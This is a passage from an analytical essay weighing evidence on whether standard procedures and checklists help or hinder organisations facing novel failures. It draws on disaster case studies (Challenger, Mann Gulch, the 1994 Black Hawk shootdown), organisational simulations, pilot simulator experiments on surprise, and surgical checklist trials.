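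Challenger is less clearly a case of novelty. NASA knew about the O-ring damage and had a procedure for reviewing it, so the failure was largely anticipated, but the cold was new. On the eve of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they lacked the data to persuade the managers. Vaughan argues that NASA demanded numbers in its reviews and gave little weight to an engineer's unease. That demand makes sense for a familiar hazard, but no shuttle had flown in such cold, so nobody could have had numbers from it.

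This is the best evidence for the strong claim, because a rule about evidence helped to defeat a warning. But without a formal review, the engineers might have had no occasion to object. Vaughan also blames schedule pressure and the loss of information between parts of the organisation, and one launch decision can't show how much each of these contributed.

### Practice that drifts away from the rules

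NASA's official standard changed, but staff can also gradually stop following written rules that stay the same. Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, called this practical drift. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines an accident on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board.

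In Snook's account, planners write rules for situations in which every unit depends on the others. On most days the units hardly interact, so each finds the rules clumsy and adopts shortcuts that suit its own work. Because nothing goes wrong, the shortcuts become normal, but each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rules. When the units have to work together on an unusual day, they act on false beliefs about one another.

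In Iraq, the rules required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before anyone else entered it, but the army's helicopters had long gone in first. The air force's orders for the day gave no details of the helicopter flight. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the controller in the radar aircraft did not tell the fighter pilots about it, and they did not know that friendly helicopters were there.

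Practical drift could affect an AI service in a similar way. Suppose a written procedure requires the team that runs a customer assistant to tell the content-filter team about every change to the assistant's instructions. After months of harmless changes, the assistant team stops mentioning small ones. Then a small change lets the assistant answer in a language nobody has tested the filter on. The filter team looks for the fault in its own software because it assumes it would have heard about any change.

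The shootdown does not clearly count against procedures. Planners had foreseen that pilots might mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy and had written rules to prevent it. Had everyone followed those rules, the helicopters would probably have been safe. Leveson, Allen and Storey attribute the accident to inadequate control over safety at every level of the organisation. On their reading, somebody should have checked whether practice still matched the rules and corrected one or the other. The petrochemical operators altered a third of their steps and still completed every task, which suggests that drift is common and mostly harmless. It may become dangerous mainly when another team relies on the altered step.

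### Plans and audits that reassure

A plan that nobody could carry out can also mislead people. The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents". He describes how he came to the idea in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, an essay he wrote during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. He had gone to Alaska to study the response to the 1989 grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez, and read the oil industry's plans for a large spill.

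The planners assumed that of 4,000 barrels of spilled oil, 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimmers would collect 1,000 and another 1,000 would disperse. Of the 1,600 that reached the shore, crews would recover 1,500. In total, the planners expected to recover 2,500 barrels, or 62.5%. Clarke counts 20% recovery as success and says that nobody had ever achieved it on open water. The planners had taken assumptions that held for small spills in sheltered water and applied them to big spills with little change.

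When regulators, courts or the public demand proof that an organisation can cope with a disaster it has never experienced, its planners borrow from a smaller problem they understand. Regulators approve the plan, and people feel safer. Guillén's (2001) review of Clarke's book *Mission Improbable* (1999) gives the example of electricity companies that based their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for storms and floods.

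Guillén notes that Clarke wavers over what effect the plan has. In parts of the book the plan goes unused and has no effect, which is close to the weak claim. Towards the end, Clarke says that belief in the plan makes an organisation less vigilant and less inclined to learn, which is the strong claim. Guillén suspects the strong claim is correct but wants clearer support for it. He also credits Clarke with describing several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm, so Clarke is not condemning planning in general.

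Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a related process in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely inspect the work itself, so they inspect the system that is supposed to control it. Organisations respond by producing records that auditors can check. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. The records may become detached from the work, which carries on as before, or the demands of the audit may take over the work and make it worse. Only the second would support the strong claim. The first would still do harm if managers trusted the records and stopped looking for problems themselves.

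An AI company might adapt its plan for a server failure to deal with a misbehaving model, keeping a rollback as the main step. An auditor could confirm that the plan exists, that an executive has signed it and that staff review it every year, without learning whether the old model still works with the company's current software. Mace's teams may well have had their paperwork in order when they discovered during an outage that they had no safe rollback.

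Postmortems can have the same weakness. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that officials often produce reports on the lessons of a disaster to prove they have acted. A company that adds a checklist question after each incident may be doing the same, unless somebody checks that the new question would have caught the fault.

### Mann Gulch

Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, examined a routine that stopped making sense while a team was carrying it out, unlike the Alaskan plans, which never fitted a large spill. On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute into remote areas) landed near a fire at Mann Gulch in Montana and joined a ranger already there. The spotters in the aircraft had judged it a "10:00 fire", one the crew would have under control by ten the next morning.

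At about 5:40 p.m. the foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading the crew towards the river when he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. He turned the men uphill through tall grass and told them to drop their tools. Next he set light to the grass ahead and shouted at everyone to shelter on the burnt patch, where the main fire would have no fuel. Nobody obeyed. Dodge survived in the ashes, two others escaped through a crevice in the ridge, and 13 men died.

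Weick thinks the crew stopped understanding the fire as its organisation broke down, and that each problem made the other worse. The men expected a 10:00 fire, so they took comfort from small signs, such as Dodge stopping to eat and a colleague taking photographs. Dodge had also moved his second in command to the front of the line for a time, away from his usual place at the back, where he repeated orders and made sure everyone understood them. When Dodge told firefighters to throw away their tools, he took away what made them a crew. His last order seemed insane to the men, who barely knew him.

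An incident lead could face the same disbelief if she told engineers to stop diagnosing the problem and shut down a model whose error rate looked normal. The order would be right if the model were giving users dangerous advice, but engineers who had just joined the call from other teams might keep restarting servers, because that is what they do in an outage.

Weick's psychological claims go further than the evidence. He relied on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*, and Maclean did not begin gathering documents until 1976, long after Dodge had died. The two other survivors remembered what happened before they reached safety less accurately than what happened afterwards. Nobody can know whether the men who died felt that they had ceased to be firefighters. They also had very little time. The fire eventually reached 610 feet a minute, fast enough to cover 200 yards in about a minute,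 and a well-organised crew might also have run.

The label "10:00 fire" probably made the men slower to recognise the danger, which fits the strong claim. But the crew had few formal procedures, and none for an escape fire. Dodge improvised the tactic, and the Forest Service later taught it to its firefighters as a procedure.

### The trouble with famous disasters

Researchers chose Challenger, the Black Hawks, the Exxon Valdez and Mann Gulch because they ended badly, and follow-up studies have tended to examine more disasters. Vaughan's later preface discusses the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) draws on Weick's ideas to study a 2013 fire in Arizona that killed 19 firefighters.

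Dekker objects that accident studies leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong, and his objection applies to these cases too. Vaughan comes closest to meeting it, because she followed the O-ring reviews through years of safe flights. The Challenger disaster happened on the shuttle's 25th mission. The previous 24 had returned safely after much the same review process, although the damage NASA was prepared to accept had grown over that time.

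A detailed case can still establish that a mechanism is possible and show how its steps connect.

### Two simulations

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploitation, using and refining what an organisation already knows, from exploration, trying things whose value is uncertain. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from their results do more and more of it. March thinks this makes them effective in the short run but can destroy them in the long run.

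His model represents reality as 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of 50 people believes 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about every fact. The organisation has a "code", which stands for its procedures, norms and rules, and which starts with no opinions. In each period, a person who disagrees with an opinion in the code adopts that opinion with probability p₁, the rate of socialisation. The code, in turn, learns from the people who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, it switches to their view with probability:

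1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ

Here p₂ is the code's learning rate, and k is the number of those better-informed people who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, the code has an 87.5% chance of switching. March ran each combination of settings 80 times and measured how much of reality the code and the people had right.

Eventually everybody agrees with the code and learning stops, whether or not the shared beliefs are true. The code ends up most accurate when it learns quickly from people who are slow to adopt it, because only people who still disagree can correct it. At the same average learning rate, a mixture of fast and slow learners also does better than a uniform group. Fast learners get most of the benefit from improvements that come mainly from slow learners, so nobody has a personal incentive to learn slowly.

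March then let reality change by giving each fact a 2% chance of reversing per period, or about three reversals every five periods. With a fixed staff, the code improved for a while and then declined until it was no better than chance, because everyone shared the same outdated beliefs. When each person had a 10% chance of being replaced per period, the code stayed moderately accurate. The recruits knew less on average than the people who left, but they disagreed with the code more often and were sometimes right.

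If a company's runbooks are its organisational code, then the faster staff absorb them, the less able the company is to correct them. An on-call team might guard against this by asking new engineers, before they read the runbook, how they would diagnose an incident.

The result depends on some severe assumptions. Nobody in the model observes reality directly, whereas engineers learn from a real outage that something they believed was false. Yet the code can identify people whose beliefs are more accurate than its own, which real managers often can't do. March argues for a balance between exploration and exploitation, but with a fixed staff and a stable reality, slow socialisation works best in his model throughout the range he tested. That is partly because he measures knowledge at the end and ignores the harm mistakes do along the way.

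Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham (2009), in *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules*, simulate an organisation pursuing a flow of business opportunities. They define structure as constraint on action, so more rules mean more structure. Rules make action fast and reliable but suit fewer opportunities than improvisation, which uses up limited attention and leads to more mistakes. The researchers vary the amount of structure and the market's speed, complexity, ambiguity and unpredictability.

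As the market became less predictable, the best amount of structure fell and the range of amounts that worked well narrowed, so a company in an unpredictable market has to get the amount nearly right. In the simulation, too much structure also did less damage than too little. Davis and colleagues conclude that new firms should add structure quickly in every kind of market, and they cite Weick's study of Mann Gulch as evidence of what happens to organisations with too little structure.

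Their results favour a few simple rules combined with improvisation for unpredictable work. A company launching its first voice assistant might insist on a small initial audience and a tested rollback, and leave most other decisions to the engineers. But the simulation concerns opportunities, and mishandling a failure can do far more harm than missing an opportunity, which only forfeits the gain it would have brought. Erring towards too many rules may therefore not be safer when the aim is to prevent disasters.

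### Routines that change

In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland separate the general idea of a routine from each occasion when people carry it out. Everyone in a company may agree that hiring means attracting, screening and choosing candidates, but no two hires go exactly the same way. A written procedure is only a record or a guide, and may match neither the general idea nor what people do. Feldman and Pentland reject the approach of March and of Davis and colleagues, who treat rules mainly as constraints that people either follow or replace with improvisation.

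Routines change because of these differences between occasions. Someone adjusts the routine to suit a particular case. If the adjustment works, she and her colleagues remember it and repeat it, and eventually their general idea of the routine changes. Feldman had observed this in a university housing department and described it in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (2000). Every year its staff repeated tasks such as hiring, training and opening the residence halls. They changed their methods when the results fell short, a solution created a new problem, or they saw a chance to do better.

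On this account, a team that often uses a runbook should be better prepared for surprises than one that never does, because its members have seen the procedure succeed and fail in many slightly different situations. An engineer might find that restarting a server works only after she has stopped new requests, tell her colleagues, and later use the same step in an incident that no runbook covers.

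The housing study also helps balance the accident cases, because Feldman did not choose it for a disaster. But she observed changes over years in recurring work, whereas a team may get only one chance to deal with a novel failure. Feldman and Pentland's mechanism closely resembles Snook's, because in both, people keep the adjustments that seem to work. In the housing department this improved the routine, but in Iraq it left units with false beliefs about one another. At NASA, people kept accepting damage because the shuttle kept returning. The outcome may depend on whether the people affected hear about a change and whether success is a reliable sign that the change was safe.

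### Rules that help and rules that coerce

In *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), Paul Adler and Bryan Borys argue that the design of a rule matters more than the number of rules. They were trying to explain why employees resented formal procedures in some studies and welcomed them in others. They attribute the difference to two kinds of procedure: coercive ones, which managers write to force compliance from people they don't trust, and enabling ones, which managers write to help people who already want to do the job well.

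Adler and Borys draw on research into machine design to identify four features of enabling procedures. The first is repair, which means that users can fix a procedure when it breaks down and do not have to treat every departure as a violation. Internal transparency lets users see how the procedure works and why each step is there. Global transparency lets them see how their part fits into the wider process. Flexibility lets them decide when to skip or change a step.

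A coercive runbook might tell an engineer to restart the server three times and then call a manager. An enabling one might explain that a restart clears a full memory, show what the memory graph should look like before and after, and list the other services a restart will interrupt. An engineer facing a new fault could see from the graph that the memory was never full and abandon the runbook after a minute, instead of restarting the server three times. She could then add a note for the next engineer.

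The distinction addresses Merton's concern, because staff who know the purpose of a rule are less likely to treat following it as an end in itself. It also helps with practical drift, since people who can see who depends on a step have a reason not to drop it quietly. It would have helped less at NASA, where the engineers understood their procedures well and could revise the standard themselves. Adler and Borys value the freedom to repair a rule, but people can use that same freedom to relax it a little each time.

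Adler and Borys built their theory largely from research on employees' attitudes and on equipment design, so it is no better tested against novel failures than the accounts it opposes. Researchers would also be reasoning in a circle if they called a procedure enabling only after it had worked, but they can avoid this by checking for the four features in advance. They could give one group of engineers a runbook with the reasons for each step and another group the same steps without the reasons, then present both with a failure that the runbook doesn't fit. If the first group abandoned the runbook no sooner than the second, the reasons would not have helped in the situation where they should matter most.

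## Simulator experiments with pilots, surgical teams and reactor operators

Researchers can run such tests in a simulator, where they can present the same failure to many people without hurting anyone. Most of the evidence comes from pilots, surgical teams and reactor operators, because airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants already train staff in simulators. The researchers choose the failure in advance, so their experiments avoid the selection bias that weakens studies of famous disasters. But participants know they are in no danger, and they usually expect something to go wrong.

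### Familiar emergencies without a warning

A wing stalls, losing lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Pilots routinely practise recovering by lowering the nose and adding power. When a Colgan Air flight stalled on its approach to land in 2009, the captain pulled the nose up instead. The aircraft crashed in Clarence Center, New York, killing 50 people. Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal Flight Events*, discusses the crash as one of several accidents in which pilots mishandled an emergency they had rehearsed.

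Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) suspected that the way pilots rehearse emergencies leaves them less prepared for unexpected ones. Pilots in training usually know which emergency is coming, so they practise the response but hardly practise recognising when they need it. The researchers tested 18 airline pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots faced a stall, an engine failure during take-off and wind shear (an abrupt change in the wind) near the ground, both in the form familiar from training and in an unexpected form that could occur on a real flight.

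In the familiar form, the pilots responded correctly and in much the same way. In the unexpected form, they took longer, their responses were less appropriate and more varied, and some could not tell what had happened. Casner and his co-authors concluded that the pilots had learned by rote to respond to the signs of a particular exercise.

Kinney criticises the set-up because an accomplice of the researchers sat in the other pilot's seat and acted only on request, whereas a real crew would solve the problem together. The researchers also told the pilots that their personal skill was not being assessed, which may have made them try less hard. But these conditions presumably applied to the familiar events too, so they explain the difference only if a colleague's help matters more during a surprising event.

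Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2014) mainly compared simulator models in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, but they also tested pilots with a surprise stall. According to Kinney, 73% of the pilots recovered correctly at the first attempt from both a high-altitude and a low-altitude stall, and instructors trained the others until they could too. The pilots then flew an approach on which they expected any trouble to come late, but a strong tailwind stalled the aircraft early. Only 22% applied the correct procedure. There was no control condition, so part of the drop may reflect a harder exercise. Not knowing the procedure can't explain the drop, because all the pilots had just performed it correctly.

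Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) added the missing control in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. At a Dutch research institute, 20 airline pilots practised recovering from stalls and other dangerous attitudes. Each then faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and half faced the surprise first. For the surprise, the researchers pretended to start a new part of the experiment, about illusions of motion. They asked the pilot to look away and rate his motion sickness just as a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

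The researchers used the flight data to check four parts of the official recovery procedure.

| Part of the recovery procedure | Pilots who did it, with warning | Pilots who did it, by surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Answer stall warnings promptly and avoid causing new ones | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
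| Use the trim control to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The average pilot did 2.3 of the four things with a warning and 1.0 without one, and no pilot did more of them when surprised. Average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although some of that delay must come from looking away. Every pilot still recovered without approaching a critical safety limit, and the aircraft lost on average only about 190 feet more than with a warning. The results with a warning suggest that many pilots had not fully learned the procedure, and Landman and colleagues accept that better training might have made them resistant to surprise.

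A stall is an anticipated failure with a known remedy, so these experiments test neither the weak claim nor the strong one. They do suggest that a procedure may help less with anticipated failures than its writers expect, because people have to recognise the failure before they can apply the procedure. An on-call engineer may know the runbook for expired keys well, but if the keys expire ten minutes after a new release, she may still spend an hour examining the release.

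### Startle and surprise

Psychologists distinguish two reactions that could interfere with recognising an emergency. Startle is a rapid physical and emotional reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a reaction to a mismatch between events and expectations, and it can occur without any alarm. In the model that Landman and colleagues use, people interpret what they see using a "frame", their current understanding of the situation. A surprised pilot may have to replace the frame before she can choose the right procedure, which takes effort and can be disrupted by stress. Rasmussen described a similar difficulty at Three Mile Island.

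The trick in the Dutch stall experiment affected pilots mainly by surprising them. On scales from 0 to 10, pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 on average with a warning and 8.4 without one, and their startle at 1.2 with a warning and 4.3 without. Anxiety and the increase in heart rate did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of startle from those of surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short simulated flights, with events including an engine failure, a lightning strike, a blank flight display and heavy cargo breaking loose. As they flew, they heard a series of digits and had to click a button once for an odd digit and twice for an even one. The speed of their responses indicated how much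 attention they had to spare.

Pilots clicked in response to digits 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point of startle on a five-point scale. Surprise was not significantly associated with speed, and neither startle nor surprise was significantly associated with accuracy. The effect of startle was modest. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 0.2 seconds, while the engine failure added 0.26 seconds even after the researchers adjusted for startle and surprise. The researchers suggest that their surprising events may have been too simple to require much rethinking. The digit task is also an indirect measure, since a pilot may ignore the digits because she is dealing well with the failure.

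Kinney's own experiments point more towards difficulty recognising the problem. University students and private and commercial pilots flew expected and unexpected stalls and engine failures while she recorded their heart rates and eye movements. Participants performed worse when the event was unexpected, but those with stronger physical reactions did not perform worse than the others. In the unexpected engine failure, pilots seemed to focus on too few instruments. In the unexpected stall, their eye movements suggested they had not realised what was happening.

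A loud noise can also disrupt flying without any failure in the aircraft. Kinney describes an experiment by Martin and colleagues in which pilots had to abandon a landing in bad weather just after hearing a fire bell and a bang. About a third performed worse than they did on a second approach without the noise. Some recovered quickly and others took much longer, and neither age nor flying hours predicted which. Kinney points out that nobody measured whether the noise had startled the pilots. There was no fire, so the bell may instead have confused or distracted them.

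The evidence on the effect of experience is mixed. Kinney found no significant difference in performance between students, less experienced pilots and commercial pilots, but in the experiment with digits, pilots with more flying hours slowed down less. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* (2023) lists the effect of experience as an open question, along with how intense or threatening an event must be to startle a pilot.

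Urgency may matter as well as surprise. In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* (Peng, Niu and colleagues, 2025), 27 trainees flew a simulated single-engine aircraft and faced both a stall and an instrument failure, which they had plenty of time to deal with. They strayed further from their assigned heading, height and speed in the stall, with an average error index of 0.073 against 0.064. A stall pushes an aircraft off its height and speed whatever the pilot does, so this difference is weak evidence about skill. Anxiety rose above its starting level by the same amount after both events.

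In a second experiment, 25 trainees flew a less familiar twin-engine aircraft, and an urgent failure impaired their flying much more. Peng and colleagues infer that familiarity protects pilots. But the participants were also different, and the urgent failure was a failed engine instead of a stall, so unfamiliarity may not be the reason.

If startle is the main difficulty, a brief drill for regaining control of attention might help in any emergency, including one that no procedure describes. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM developed such a drill for European regulators and tried it with 40 volunteer pilots. According to NLR's *Startle Effect Management*, pilots who applied it collected information more effectively after an unexpected event, and classroom teaching worked better when combined with simulator practice. NLR thought pilots would need more repetition for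 the benefit to last.

This is limited but interesting evidence against the weak claim, because the technique is a standard procedure and doesn't depend on knowing what has failed. But the organisations that designed the technique also ran the trial, and they scored it with KLM's own scheme for rating pilots' behaviour. Collecting information is also only the first step in dealing with a failure.

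### Practice that is always the same

If rote learning explains Casner's results, pilots who practise the same failures in a less predictable way should cope better with a surprise. The Dutch team that ran the surprise-stall experiment reported a test of this in 2018. Regulations at the time required standardised scenarios in pilots' periodic tests, and airlines could make the training before those tests just as predictable.

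The team recruited 20 airline pilots and assigned ten to each group at random, except for three pilots it moved to balance the groups' experience. The simulator behaved like a small twin-propeller aircraft, which was largely unfamiliar to the pilots. Both groups made 14 practice runs, which took about half an hour in total. An engine failed around take-off in six runs, the rudder failed on the approach to a runway in four, and an engine failed on the approach in the other four.

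For the predictable group, the researchers presented each kind of failure in a block, repeated the same version several times, and told the pilots beforehand what would fail and how to respond. For the varied group, they mixed the kinds of failure and changed details such as the timing, the wind and the side on which the engine failed. They told these pilots only that something would go wrong and explained the failure after the first run of each pair. As expected, the varied group generally took longer to identify the failures during practice.

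The main test combined things the pilots had practised separately. During take-off, the right engine gradually lost power until it produced 40% of its thrust. Later, the rudder lost 80% of its effectiveness. When one engine pulls harder than the other, the aircraft turns and rolls towards the weaker side, and the pilot must counter this with the rudder and the ailerons (movable surfaces on the wings that control roll). Below about 80 knots, the controls can't counter full power from a single engine. Adding power to the good engine, which is a natural way to regain speed, makes the roll worse.

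A pilot could land safely by staying fast, or by coming down steeply with little power. Neither group had practised such a landing, so the failure was new mainly because of the response it needed. Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group. Of the other eight, four came down elsewhere and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power.

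The varied group did not call out the faults significantly faster, so its advantage seems to come from understanding how the aircraft behaved. Pilots in that group used an average of 19% of full throttle on the good engine as they slowed to 80 knots, compared with 56% in the predictable group. The varied group also rated the events as easier to understand.

Before the main test, both groups faced an unrelated surprise in which the airspeed indicator began to read too low after take-off, with the error growing by one knot every second. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the fault and the predictable group 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice evidently helped pilots apply familiar principles in a new combination. It did not measurably improve their general ability to handle surprises, although a test with ten pilots in each group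 could have missed a moderate improvement.

The varied group also practised a wider range of failures, which may explain part of the large difference in landings, separately from the unpredictability. According to the list of practice runs, the predictable group had right-engine failures only on take-offs that the pilots had to abandon, so whenever they practised flying on one engine, the left one had failed. The varied group had flown with failures on both sides. The main test involved the right engine, so the problem was less familiar to the predictable group. Two of its pilots used the engines to steer, but only in the wrong direction.

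Three pilots in the varied group had lost roll control during practice, which may have taught them a memorable lesson, but the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded. The researchers did not train anyone to full proficiency, and they ran the tests soon after practice, so nobody knows how long the advantage would last.

The experiment compared predictable training with varied training and included no checklists. Its result supports the strong claim only if following standard procedures leads organisations to train people predictably. Even then, a third group with no practice would be necessary, because the predictable group may have done worse than the varied group but better than pilots who had never practised an engine failure. In that case, predictable training would have helped pilots less than varied training did, but would not have made them worse.

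Kinney summarises two other pieces of research on practised and unpractised failures. McKinney and Davis (2003) asked experienced pilots to rate the decisions described in US Air Force accident reports. More flying hours went with better handling of an emergency if the pilot had practised the whole situation, but not if the pilot had practised only a malfunction within it, which fits the weak claim.

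In an earlier study by McKinney (1993), pilots leading a formation diagnosed unusual malfunctions less well if they had more than 500 hours' experience than if they had fewer. Of all this research, that finding comes closest to supporting the long-term version of the strong claim, in which years of routine weaken diagnosis. But the comparison is observational, and commanders may give more difficult flights to more experienced leaders.

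### Checklists in simulated operating rooms

Arriaga and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, tested 17 operating-room teams from three institutions in 106 simulated crises. The researchers randomly assigned each team to handle half its crises with a set of checklists available and the rest from memory. According to NEJM Clinician, the crises included cardiac arrest, a severe allergic reaction, heavy bleeding and air in the bloodstream.

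Teams missed 6% of the essential steps with the checklists and 23% without them. After adjusting for the hospital, the scenario, learning and fatigue, Arriaga and colleagues estimated that the checklists reduced the risk of missing a step by 72% (95% confidence interval 58% to 82%). Every team did better with the checklists. Each team worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between teams cannot explain the result.

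These checklists are for emergencies. Teams use the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, by contrast, at set points in every operation, and researchers have studied it with real patients. The designers of the emergency checklists chose 12 of the most common operating-room crises and identified 46 essential steps for handling them. In the trial, teams faced crises that the checklists covered, and researchers measured whether they completed such steps. The trial could not show how many patients the checklists would save.

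The trial is therefore strong evidence that procedures help with anticipated failures, even under pressure. It does not show what would happen in a crisis that no checklist covered. The team might soon set the checklists aside and do as well as it would have without them, as the weak claim implies. Or it might waste minutes searching through them, or treat the patient for the listed crisis that looked most similar.

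The break-even formula for procedures gives some idea of how much that would matter. The checklists cut missed steps by 17 percentage points in the listed crises. If, for illustration, they raised missed steps in an unlisted crisis from 40% to 50%, they would still reduce missed steps overall as long as fewer than 17/27, or 63%, of crises were unlisted.

Written aids can also slow people down. *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* describes an experiment on emergency descents, which pilots make when the cabin loses pressure. Crews working from memory sometimes forgot the speedbrake, which adds drag so the aircraft can descend faster, and their descents took longer. Crews reading the checklist took more time to complete its steps but did not make this mistake, and in this case accuracy mattered more than speed. Leveson's crew with 20 seconds left would have less time to read and would depend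 on having learned the steps beforehand.

The Flight Safety Foundation describes research by Gillen, who put 40 two-pilot crews through a low-altitude and a high-altitude scenario in a simulator. He argues that pilots in an emergency tend to respond in patterns they have seen before. That helps if the new emergency resembles an old one, but if the resemblance is superficial, a memorised procedure could mislead a crew just as a written one could.

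### Reactor crews whose procedures did not quite fit

Reactor operators have faced simulated emergencies closer to the kind that the strong claim concerns. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied crews at two American nuclear plants for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The crews had detailed emergency procedures, and the researchers wanted to know whether following them was enough or whether operators still needed to diagnose what was happening.

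The experiments used variants of two emergencies. In one, coolant leaked from the reactor's high-pressure circuit into a connected system built for lower pressure. In the other, the plant lost its normal means of removing heat from the reactor. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part in each emergency, making 38 cases. The researchers analysed video recordings of what the crews said and did.

The procedures did not fully address some aspects of these emergencies. In a number of cases, crews dealt with the gaps by forming their own explanation of the plant's behaviour and planning a response, while continuing to use the procedures. This is much as Dekker recommends when he describes a procedure as one resource among several. These cases are evidence against the most extreme form of the strong claim, that people with detailed instructions stop thinking for themselves.

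Working through the steps may still have delayed the crews in noticing the gaps, or it may have kept them from being overwhelmed. The recordings cannot settle this, because no crew faced the same emergency without procedures. The emergencies were also only partly new, since the procedures covered much of the necessary response. Even testing some crews without the procedures would not have shown how operators perform if they learned the work without them.

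### A crisis with no checklist

None of these experiments tested the same team on a failure outside its procedures both with and without those procedures. Arriaga and colleagues varied whether teams had checklists, but used crises that the checklists covered. Roth and colleagues used emergencies that the procedures did not fully fit, but every crew had the procedures. The experiments with pilots varied the warning or the training.

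A surgical simulator could combine the two designs. Teams would have a set of checklists for half of their crises, as in the trial by Arriaga and colleagues, but the checklists would not cover some of the crises. Some of the uncovered crises should closely resemble a covered one, because a checklist seems most likely to do harm when it wrongly appears to fit. Others should resemble none of the covered crises, to show whether teams waste time searching the checklists. Researchers would need to measure the simulated patient's condition and the time until correct treatment, since the uncovered crises would have no checklist steps to count.

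A team would recognise a novel crisis if it faced the same one again, so each team would need two different unlisted crises of similar difficulty, one with the checklists and one without. The researchers would have to vary which came first. They would also have to include enough listed crises that the teams kept finding the checklists useful. If most crises were unlisted, the teams would soon learn to ignore the checklists, and the results would not show any harm caused by relying on them.

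The experiment would need many more teams than existing experiments had. Suppose 50% of teams treat an unlisted crisis correctly without checklists and 35% do so with them. If each team faced one such crisis, researchers would need about 170 teams in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Testing every team in both conditions would reduce the number needed, but 17 teams would probably still be too few.

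## Field studies of checklists and standardisation in hospitals and industry

Arriaga and colleagues tested crisis checklists in a simulator, where no real patient was at risk. To find out whether a checklist saves lives, researchers have to follow thousands of real operations. They have done this mainly for the World Health Organization's surgical checklist.

### Deaths before and after the WHO checklist

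The WHO checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items guard against a familiar mistake, such as operating on the wrong part of the body, forgetting antibiotics or leaving a sponge inside the patient. In a few more general items, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon reviews any critical or unexpected steps. These might help even with problems that nobody has listed. Introductions, for example, might make people more willing to follow a leader in an emergency, since the smokejumpers at Mann Gulch ignored a foreman they barely knew.

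Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed 3,733 surgical patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The benefit varied widely between hospitals. Complications became less common at all eight, but the change was statistically significant at only three. The largest fall, from 21.4% to 5.5%, was at a hospital in a poorer country. Wound infections there dropped from 20.5% to 3.6%. The proportion of its patients given antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, which probably explains most of the improvement. At the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due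 to chance.

The fall in complications at one of those four hospitals is harder to explain. The researchers tracked six safety steps, including checking the patient's airway and counting sponges. This hospital completed all six for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% with it, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how consistently teams held them. Each hospital in the study also learned where its own care was deficient before it introduced the checklist, and three changed where staff gave antibiotics. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the checklist and these other changes.

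### Ontario, South Carolina and Scotland

Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist quickly. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months afterwards. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

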